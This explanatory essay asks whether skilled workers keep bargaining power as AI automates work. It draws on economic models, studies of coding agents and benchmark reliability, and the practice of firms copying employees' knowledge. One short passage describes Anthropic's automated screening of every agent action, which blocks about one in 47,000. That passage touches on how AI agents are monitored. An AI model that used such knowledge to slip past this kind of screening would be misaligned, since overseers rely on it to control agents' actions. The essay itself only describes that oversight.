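L Rudolf L, in an essay on capital after AGI, expects AI to eventually do the directing too. The essay first argues that money buys talent poorly today, because investors have trouble recognising talent in fields they don't know, talent is scarce, and the most talented people often care more about their work than about money. For example, Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded. Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history and employs almost as many people, but SpaceX has been far more successful.

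AI that replaces labour would remove all three obstacles. Once somebody has identified an excellent AI researcher, anyone who can pay for the compute can run a copy, and the copy has no personal mission that money can't buy. Venture capital funds could then turn money directly into hundreds of AI-run companies, without looking for founders. L Rudolf L allows for a narrow scenario in which AI remains mostly a tool and entrepreneurs still succeed because they supply direction. Skilled people could gain on capital owners only in that scenario, and could keep the gain only while it lasts.

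Two rocket companies are weak evidence about talent in general, but the argument about copying does not depend on them. Copying would also hurt some investors. If every fund can run the same AI founder, none of them gains an advantage from it, and hundreds of similar companies will compete away each other's profits. The gain would go to capital owners who hold things that nobody can copy cheaply, such as compute, land or an established customer base. Founders would therefore lose whether or not investors in the copied companies profit.

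Investors would also need a way to tell good companies from bad ones. L Rudolf L accepts that judging AI systems may be hard. But a fund that can start hundreds of companies cheaply doesn't have to judge them in advance, because it can keep the ones whose products sell. This might work for phone apps, where failures cost little money and customers quickly notice a bad product. It would work badly for bridges or medicines, where someone has to find the errors before the product is used.

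Restrepo (2025) describes in *We Won't be Missed* how wages fall to the cost of the compute that could do the same work. People with a skill can earn a scarcity premium as long as AI can't do some essential task that requires it. The premium disappears when AI learns the last such task. In the four-task example, this happens at a machine quality of 4, where the person's work is worth only the rent of the fourth machine.

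The value of human direction drops suddenly if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms. If compute is the constraint, the drop isn't sudden, because firms automate the last task only once wages have risen to the cost of doing it by computer. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a study of economy-wide wages, finds that faster automation speeds up wage growth up to a threshold, beyond which it slows wage growth. If automation far outpaces capital accumulation, wages stop growing and the labour share falls towards zero.

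### What comparative advantage protects

Some economists reply that people would still have work even if AI could do everything better. They rely on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that both sides can gain from trade if each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, used this principle to answer L Rudolf L. Over the past three centuries, less able workers have competed with many millions of abler ones, yet their incomes rose because they could specialise and trade with these competitors. Tabarrok expects that people will likewise have work because the supply of AI will be limited.

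Suppose a machine can produce reports worth $100 or write 20 letters in an hour, while a person can produce reports worth $5 or write 10 letters. The machine is better at both, but its lead is smaller in letters. An hour she spends on letters frees half an hour of machine time, which can produce reports worth $50, so an employer would pay her up to $50. Now suppose owners build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs only $2. She is still relatively better at letters, but nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour to write them, because half an hour of machine time can do the same work for that price.

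Comparative advantage determines which work she does, but what she can earn depends on the price of machine time. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor any minimum level of pay. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that pay could fall too low to live on. In a follow-up to the original post, Tabarrok conceded that higher wages are not guaranteed but still thought them likely.

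Restrepo is more optimistic about workers' total pay. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI, because they could keep producing without it. This guarantee fails if they also need land or energy, since they would have to compete with AI's owners for those resources. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand their supply.

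History also gives the claim little support. Tabarrok puts labour's share of income at 50 to 60 percent for at least 200 years, despite enormous automation. Noahpinion observes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. But the AI that L Rudolf L describes could learn the new tasks too, which earlier machines could not do. Even if the pattern continues, a constant labour share would mean that workers as a whole are not gaining on capital owners.

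A positive wage also doesn't give a worker bargaining power. Whether the letter writer earns 50 or 1, her wage equals the cost of a machine that could do her work, so she and her employer have no surplus to bargain over, and her employer loses nothing if she leaves. Restrepo expects people to keep some work that economic growth does not depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

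Comparative advantage may not keep people in charge of AI, either. If AI becomes relatively better at directing than at other work, the principle implies that people should do the other work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model to reflect that moving and handling objects often takes far more compute than mathematics or logic. If automating physical tasks takes enough compute, people keep doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income. Most of that share would then go to people who do physical work, and little to people whose skill is judging legal arguments or code.

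People can lose bargaining power before AI replaces them. Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that the threat of automation is enough to weaken workers in wage negotiations. The threat is greater for workers who already earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study how these rents affect which tasks firms automate. The larger a skilled worker's rent, the more her employer can save by finding a way to do without her.

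## How much skilled direction current AI needs

A firm may keep a person in charge of an AI system because the system can't do part of the task, because nobody can rely on the result until someone checks it, or because a law, contract or custom requires a person to be responsible for the result. One person often meets all three needs. A doctor who reviews an AI system's treatment plan may have information the system lacks and may catch a mistake, and the doctor also signs the prescription. But better AI affects each need differently.

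| Why a person is involved | What would end the need | Who can fill the role |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot do part of the task | AI that can do it | People who can do that part |
| Nobody can rely on the result unchecked | Fewer errors and proof of it, or an automatic check | People who can recognise the errors |
| Someone has to answer for the result | A change in the law, contract or custom | People with the required licence or authority |

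When AI learns to do a missing part of a task, people are no longer needed to supply that part. The need to check the AI's work lasts longer, because users also have to find out that errors have become rare. Suppose a mistake costs a firm $50,000, and an expert charges $200 for a check that catches 80 percent of mistakes. If the AI gets 5 percent of results wrong, a check saves $2,000 on average. At 1 percent it saves $400, so the firm should still buy it, and at 0.5 percent it saves $200, which only covers the fee. But to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.5 percent, the firm would have to see about 600 correct results in a row, and it would have to start counting again for a new model or a new kind of task. Experts may therefore keep checking for some time after the AI improves, although the most a firm would pay for each check falls as errors become rarer.

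Software can take over some of the checking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a large set of AI-generated mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, so mathematicians only have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Other results still needed close reading. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Most fields have no equivalent of a formal proof, so no program can confirm in the same way that a merger makes sense or that a bridge design suits its site.

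Better AI doesn't by itself remove the need for someone to take responsibility for the result. If the law requires a licensed engineer to sign a design, it needs her signature even if a perfect AI system produced it, and she may earn a rent from her licence without ever finding a mistake. The size of that rent depends on how many others hold the licence and how long the work takes. If AI cuts the work behind each signature from 40 hours to one, the same engineers can sign forty times as many designs. Unless demand grows as much, they will compete with each other for the work.

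An employee's authority to approve something usually comes from the employer. The Rundown AI cites a case at Anthropic in which the company's AI model, Claude, diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken software pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. The engineer had the authority to make the final decision, but the company could have given it to someone else.

### Who directs a coding agent

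Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people contribute in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sessions involved about 235,000 people and took place between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about four requests, and Claude responded to each with an average of about ten actions, such as reading files, editing code or running commands. In 56 percent of sessions, the main activity was writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. In the rest, it was running software, planning changes, analysing data or writing documents.

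Anthropic had an AI model read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

The 70 percent figure measures who made the planning decisions, not whether a skilled person was needed to make them. Some planning decisions in the sessions required knowledge of the field, while others only expressed what the user wanted, as when a homeowner picks a paint colour. Users could also hand planning over to Claude. When Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per request, compared with about eight when users kept control of execution.

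To see whether knowledge mattered, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude looked at how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticed the case the script got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

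The strictest outcome measure, verified success, required an AI model to judge that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures below adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
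|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users. If a finished task is worth $1,000 and a failed one is worth nothing, then based on verified success rates, a firm gains about $130 per session by replacing a novice with an intermediate user. Replacing the intermediate user with an expert adds at most another $50, which limits how much extra the firm would pay for the expert. Expertise seems to matter more when something goes wrong. In sessions that ran into problems, experts reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent.

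Experts also got more work out of each request, about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of this difference is because experts take on different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that adds up to 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more output.

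Knowing how to program mattered surprisingly little. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software engineers, and managers did slightly better than the engineers. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. Anthropic (2025) had earlier surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and also found that they could now succeed at tasks outside their normal expertise.

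When AI lets people do skilled work outside their own field, it helps some skilled people at the expense of others. A lawyer who can use AI to build a tool that flags missing contract clauses no longer has to hire a programmer. The programmer loses a customer, and an employer who wants such a tool can now choose between programmers and lawyers.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from findings that newcomers to programming do well with it and that knowledgeable workers still matter. Claude also judged users' expertise from the same transcripts that showed whether their sessions succeeded. A user can look more expert when a session goes smoothly, because Claude has less reason to correct anything. Experts may also run tests and save their work more often, which would raise their verified success even if their results were no better than a novice's. These problems would make expertise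 look more valuable than it is.

Hidden errors could have the opposite effect. If code passes its tests but contains a subtle flaw, the session still counts as a success, so an expert who would have caught the flaw gets no credit. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or whether it earned any money. The study also excludes automated use of Claude Code with no person in the conversation. Such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in it.

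An experiment in which experts and novices used the same agent on the same tasks would avoid some of these problems. The call-centre study that Agrawal and colleagues cite can't settle the matter, because its AI advised workers rather than carrying out the tasks itself.

### What agents do without help

The companies that build AI employ highly skilled people who direct agents all day, so their records give an early indication of how quickly the need for direction is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over,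 rather than from better AI, a caution that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports.

Agents' success varied greatly between tasks. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing code to run finished models. An average across all research tasks would be little help to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone with either job.

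Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may be an expert's correction or a clarification of the request, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the help required rare skill.

Each OpenAI researcher directs more AI labour than before. According to The Rundown AI, the company's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. When OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep access to the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Skilled people who value their agents this highly may be gaining power over their colleagues but not over their employer.

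Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate is for tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, a share of all research and development work.

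Anthropic also automates some of its supervision. In August, its main internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, and the company screened each action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. No staff could read a billion decisions, so software must do nearly all of this screening. The software looks for actions that an agent should not take, which is easier to automate than judging whether a research result is correct.

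METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that help from AI explained most of the acceleration. The website Globaia summarises METR's view as "assisted not yet autonomous", since AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

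Deciding what to do next should be the hardest skill to automate. Anthropic tested it at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step. Claude did at least as well as the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The researchers chose better in the other 36 percent of cases, but a firm can benefit from their better choices only if someone can recognise those cases in advance, and otherwise it does better by following Claude every time.

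OpenAI's researchers disagree about how long their judgement will matter. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

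AI research may also be a poor guide to other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, researchers can often measure whether a change helped, and they know AI agents unusually well. Hospitals and construction firms will probably need skilled people to direct AI for longer than AI labs will.

### High scores and unreliable work

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can make AI seem to need less supervision than it does. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls current models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A model may also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

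In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models six times on each of 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers calculated both the usual share of correct answers on a single try and the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

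| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter test, which requires success on all 16 tries. Models with similar single-try scores can therefore need very different amounts of supervision. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is one point behind its successor on single tries but nine points behind on the stricter test.

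Errors compound over a long task because one bad step can ruin the product, as in the O-ring model. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds only 67 percent of the time, though agents that test their own work will do better. If the success rate of each step rises to 99.5 percent, the task succeeds 90 percent of the time. An improvement of 1.5 points in a benchmark score could therefore remove more than two thirds of the failures that people have to deal with. The need for direction could fall quickly even while scores rise slowly.

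Many of the mistakes were hard to notice. In about 40 percent of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Responses included expressions of doubt or alternatives in 39 percent of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. Someone who checked only responses with these signs of uncertainty would miss most of the errors.

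Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly while they were writing the test, so error rates in everyday use may be lower. Individual human raters got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

A person who makes more mistakes than an AI model can still be useful if she makes different ones. People did worst on logical deduction, which AI models almost always get right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. In Ide and Talamàs's economic model, the supervisor earns her wage because her mistakes differ from the AI's.

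### Needing a person without needing an expert

Almost anyone can count coffee mugs, so a firm whose AI makes mistakes of this kind will hire the cheapest attentive person to check its output. These errors create jobs, but the people in them have little bargaining power.

Expertise is worth more when only an expert would recognise an AI's errors. When GPT-5 was its leading model, OpenAI wrote that expert oversight of scientific work "remains essential", because the model sometimes invented plausible-looking citations, mechanisms or proofs and missed subtleties of the field. An error that only an expert would catch lowers a model's score as much as one that anyone could catch. To estimate how many experts a firm needs, we would therefore have to know not only the error rate but also who could have caught the errors and how much damage they would have done if nobody had.

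The tasks AI leaves to people aren't always the most skilled ones. Anthropic looked at what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payment collection, which would make them easier to replace. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts and deal with owners and tenants.

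Experts can lose importance even at a company that employs many of them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at this, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers still had to direct the agents, but they depended less on colleagues who knew the company's systems.

A better test of whether AI needs rare skill is to give the same AI to an expert and to a lower-paid, reasonably competent person, and compare their results. The Claude Code study comes closest to this test, and it found a difference in verified success of at most five points. The difference could be much larger in medicine or engineering, where a hidden mistake may do great damage.

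The decisions that AI companies most clearly keep for people require authority as well as skill. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. But a company needs far fewer people to set its priorities than to carry them out, and its owners and managers choose who sets them.

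## Whether firms can copy or replace skilled judgement

A firm that needs skilled judgement may not need the person who has it now. It might record what she knows and put it into an AI system, or use AI to let lower-paid people do her job. Either would reduce her bargaining power, even if the work takes as much judgement as before.

### Owning what the other side needs

Economists analyse this kind of dependence with the property rights theory of the firm. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set it out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). The theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When something comes up that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of an asset decides how to use it and can exclude others. People who need the asset have to bargain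 with the owner, who can therefore ask for more of what they produce together. A manager keeps her tacit knowledge even when the building she works in changes owners.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this theory to AI. One of their examples is a chain of cafés, with a headquarters and local managers who know what their neighbourhoods like. Suppose a café earns 100 a year when its manager and headquarters work together, and she could earn 60 by running it alone if she owned it. Leave aside any other jobs she could take. If each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, as in the earlier bargaining examples, they divide the 100 as follows:

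| | Manager's outside option | Headquarters' outside option | Manager gets | Headquarters gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She owns the café, and only she has the knowledge | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Headquarters owns the café, but only she has the knowledge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Headquarters owns the café and has copied her knowledge | 0 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

In the second row, her knowledge alone gets her half of the café's income. In the third she knows just as much, but headquarters can run the café almost as well without her.

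Ownership also affects how much people bother to learn. Suppose studying local tastes would take the manager time worth 70 to her and add 100 to the café's earnings, or 60 if she ran it alone. If she owned the café she would keep 80 of the extra 100, so she would do it. If headquarters owned it she would keep only 50, so she wouldn't, although she and headquarters together would have gained 30. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that managers should own the cafés as long as nobody else can have their knowledge, because that arrangement produces the most in total. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945, saying that the people on the spot should make decisions because no planner could gather everything they knew.

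### When the knowledge can change hands

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this knowledge alienable. AI can read old records, pick up know-how from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns in data that no person would notice. A shopkeeper may once have been the only one who knew which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a large retailer can now learn this from its sales data.

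Once headquarters can hold the knowledge, it may make sense for headquarters to own everything, because it can coordinate the cafés. For example, it might test a recipe in one café and sell the dish in all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the gain from coordination λ (lambda). If λ is 2, a manager's effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. They use α (alpha) for the value her effort could have if she worked alone, as a fraction of its value when she works with headquarters on her own café.

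The model has two managers and a headquarters, which divide what they produce by the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party receives the average of what it would add across the six orders in which the three could join the business. The managers can't work together without headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she could achieve alone. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two she joins last.

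Suppose a bit of extra effort by a manager is worth 1 when she and headquarters run only her café. If she owns the café, she gets 1/6 for the order in which she joins headquarters first, and α/2 for the three in which she counts as working alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, the α/2 disappears, because she has nothing to work with on her own, but the 1/6 becomes λ/6. The orders in which she joins last give her the same amount either way. She therefore has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

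λ > 1 + 3α.

A manager who could achieve 60 percent alone has an α of 0.6, so λ would have to exceed 2.8, meaning that coordination would have to nearly triple the value of her effort. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership always produces more in total when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. It can also produce more at a lower λ, because headquarters puts in more effort when it owns the cafés.

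Headquarters must also be able to handle all the information. In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.6 and headquarters can coordinate only 20 of them, λ must exceed about 8.1 by the same reasoning. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all 100, the threshold falls to 1.6.

These conditions determine which arrangement produces the most, but not who gets the income. The parties in the model choose the owner together, so managers could presumably ask for compensation before giving up their cafés and their knowledge. An employer that already owns the computers and the records may not need its employees' agreement. But employees who expect their employer to copy whatever they learn have less reason to learn it, so the firm may later have less knowledge worth copying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that this weaker incentive could reduce investment in skills.

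Some knowledge also remains hard to copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare cases, such as unusual diseases in radiology, where AI has little data to learn from. People may also be better at reading a customer's face, and local decisions may work better when conditions change quickly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these advantages to shrink as AI improves.

Firms moved simpler knowledge to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its stores when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. According to the company's co-founder, store managers' job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. The software needed only sales forecasts and rules, whereas auditing a complicated company takes knowledge that is much harder to write down.

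### When headquarters' knowledge spreads

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand, plan stock and analyse customers without a large company's resources. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but think central ownership would still prevail where businesses depend heavily on each other.

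In the café example, suppose AI lets a manager who owns her café earn 90 alone instead of 60. Her income when she works with headquarters then rises from 80 to 95. A manager who doesn't own her café gains nothing from the same knowledge unless she can afford to open one. So when knowledge spreads this way, it mainly helps people who already have the other assets they need, or who work in fields such as software where those assets are cheap.

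Goldfarb also argues that one person with AI could do work that used to take a whole department. In an innovation challenge he cites, individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Small sellers can already get logistics, payment systems and data analysis through Amazon's marketplace and the online shop provider Shopify, while making their own business decisions. But a seller who depends on one of these platforms needs an asset that someone else owns, which weakens the seller's bargaining power according to property rights theory.

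Goldfarb expects access to AI to spread widely. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. He points out that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to more powerful AI would be more limited. Competition between developers would also make it harder for any of them to take most of the gain.

However, wide access to AI could weaken large firms without strengthening experts. Goldfarb describes a future in which many people have tools that only a few highly skilled people could use before. Those few would lose an advantage too. And if a thousand restaurant owners can all make the same good forecasts, much of the benefit will go to their customers.

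### How firms collect what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the call-centre study discussed earlier as evidence that AI can extract skill from transcripts of people's work. Novices gained the most from the software, as one would expect if it passed on better workers' methods. But routine customer service is probably easier to copy than legal or engineering judgement.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) write that firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert work. They observe that few people would willingly train an apprentice to replace them, but employees whose work becomes training data are training their replacement. Current intellectual property law gives these employees little protection.

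Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to collect such data on a large scale. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company said in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. It argued that agents need real examples of how people use computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every request.

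Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) attributes the pause to sensitive data that the company had left exposed. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) mentions both the protests and an internal leak. We therefore can't tell whether the protests alone would have stopped the programme. The protests did win employees some exemptions, which one person complaining might not have achieved.

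Keystrokes and mouse clicks also reveal little about judgement, because they show that an engineer rejected a design but not why. Conversations with AI agents may reveal much more, because an expert who corrects an agent often has to explain what it got wrong. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic used transcripts to rate how much users knew about their tasks. An employer that keeps such transcripts has a written record of skills that used to leave hardly any trace.

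Firms can also buy knowledge from outsiders. AI developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training examples. Suppose 1,000 specialists each earn an extra $50,000 a year because few people have their skill, and any one of them could train an AI system to do the work. If they all refused, they would protect $50 million a year in total. But each specialist knows that refusing won't help if somebody else agrees, so she may accept little more than the value of her time. She can demand more if nobody else knows what she knows, or if the specialists can bargain as a group.

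A firm that uses AI to copy an expert's judgement may get a flawed copy. Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI can now pick up tacit knowledge from examples but usually can't put it into words for people. The firm may therefore need an expert to find out where the copy fails. The copied knowledge may also go out of date, as when tax law changes. But if one copy can serve the whole firm, a few people may be enough to test and update it, whereas the firm once needed a skilled person in every office.

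### Contracts and the ability to leave

In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in what their employees write as part of their jobs, which would usually include instructions, checklists and examples for an AI agent. Independent contractors usually keep the copyright unless they sign it away. An employee who leaves after turning her method into agent instructions can generally use the method elsewhere, but her old employer can keep using the instructions without her.

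A non-compete clause restricts her further, because it bars her from working for a competitor or starting a competing business for some time after she leaves. Its effect depends on whether the firm has copied what she knows. In the earlier bargaining example, she and her firm produced 30 together with AI. She could earn 10 on her own, and the firm would make 12 without her. Suppose a non-compete clause cuts her outside option to 2, while copying her knowledge raises the firm's to 28. Her income would then be:

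| | No non-compete clause | Non-compete clause |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has not copied her knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Firm has copied her knowledge | 10, working on her own | 2 |

The clause costs her 4 if the firm still depends on her, and 8 if it doesn't. Copying alone does limited damage to someone who can earn a good living elsewhere with the same skill. She loses most when the firm has copied her knowledge and she can't use it elsewhere.

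The US Federal Trade Commission estimated that non-compete clauses bound about 30 million American workers, or nearly one in five. It adopted a rule in 2024 to ban most of them, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. This left the matter mostly to the states. California has long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, so a software engineer there can usually threaten to join a rival even when an equally skilled engineer in another state can't.

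Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more ownership of their skills and creative work. They compare the present to the early days of online music piracy, when technology had moved faster than the law and musicians bore the cost. Such a law would help experts charge for copies of their knowledge, but it would do little for people whose knowledge is common, because a firm could buy the same knowledge from someone cheaper.

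### Letting more people do the job

A firm can replace an expert without automating the whole job if AI lets less skilled people do it. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 people in the United States and median pay of $79,000 in 2024. One would use cameras and sensors to guide every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. The other would recommend tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, and would learn from a vast number of cases that experienced technicians have handled.

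Suppose a tool lets untrained people do a certified aircraft mechanic's job equally well. If the tool costs $10,000 a year per worker and untrained people will do the job for $45,000, an airline has no reason to pay the mechanic more than $55,000. This limits her pay even though no machine can replace an aircraft part by itself. A tool that makes her more productive without opening her job to untrained people doesn't create this limit.

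Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, provide evidence on how this works across the economy. They assume that a worker has to be able to do every task in her job that machines don't do. As described earlier, this means that automation raises pay and reduces employment when it removes a job's simple tasks, and does the opposite when it removes the expert ones. Their main example compares two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers:

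| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks. For inventory clerks, it took over the most expert tasks, calculations and record-keeping, and left them counting and stocking goods.

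Accounting clerks' pay per person rose, but multiplying the number employed by hourly pay suggests that their combined pay fell by about 5 percent, while that of inventory clerks more than doubled. Pay for the accounting clerks who kept their jobs rose by less than 1 percent a year on average, during a period when US output per person nearly doubled. Their pay grew faster than inventory clerks' pay but more slowly than the economy, so it does not indicate a shift in power away from capital owners.

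The pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, and the growth of online shopping probably created many of the inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson therefore compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much occupations differ, its wages rose by about 18 percent. Occupations whose requirements rose also tended to lose workers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that these losses could have another cause. When workers become more productive, customers may not buy enough extra output to keep them all employed.

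The data end in 2018, before generative AI came into wide use, but Autor and Thompson use the same reasoning to predict its effects. Senior software engineers should gain when AI writes routine code, because they can spend more time on design and difficult problems. Writing that code was the most expert part of a junior engineer's job, so entry-level pay should fall, though more people may enter the field. If AI becomes good at diagnosis, doctors' pay may fall while nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can treat patients) earn more by taking on work that only doctors could do before.

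That last prediction depends on the law letting nurses do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has resisted this for decades. A licence can therefore protect a doctor's income from unlicensed competitors after AI has made her knowledge common, but not from other licensed doctors.

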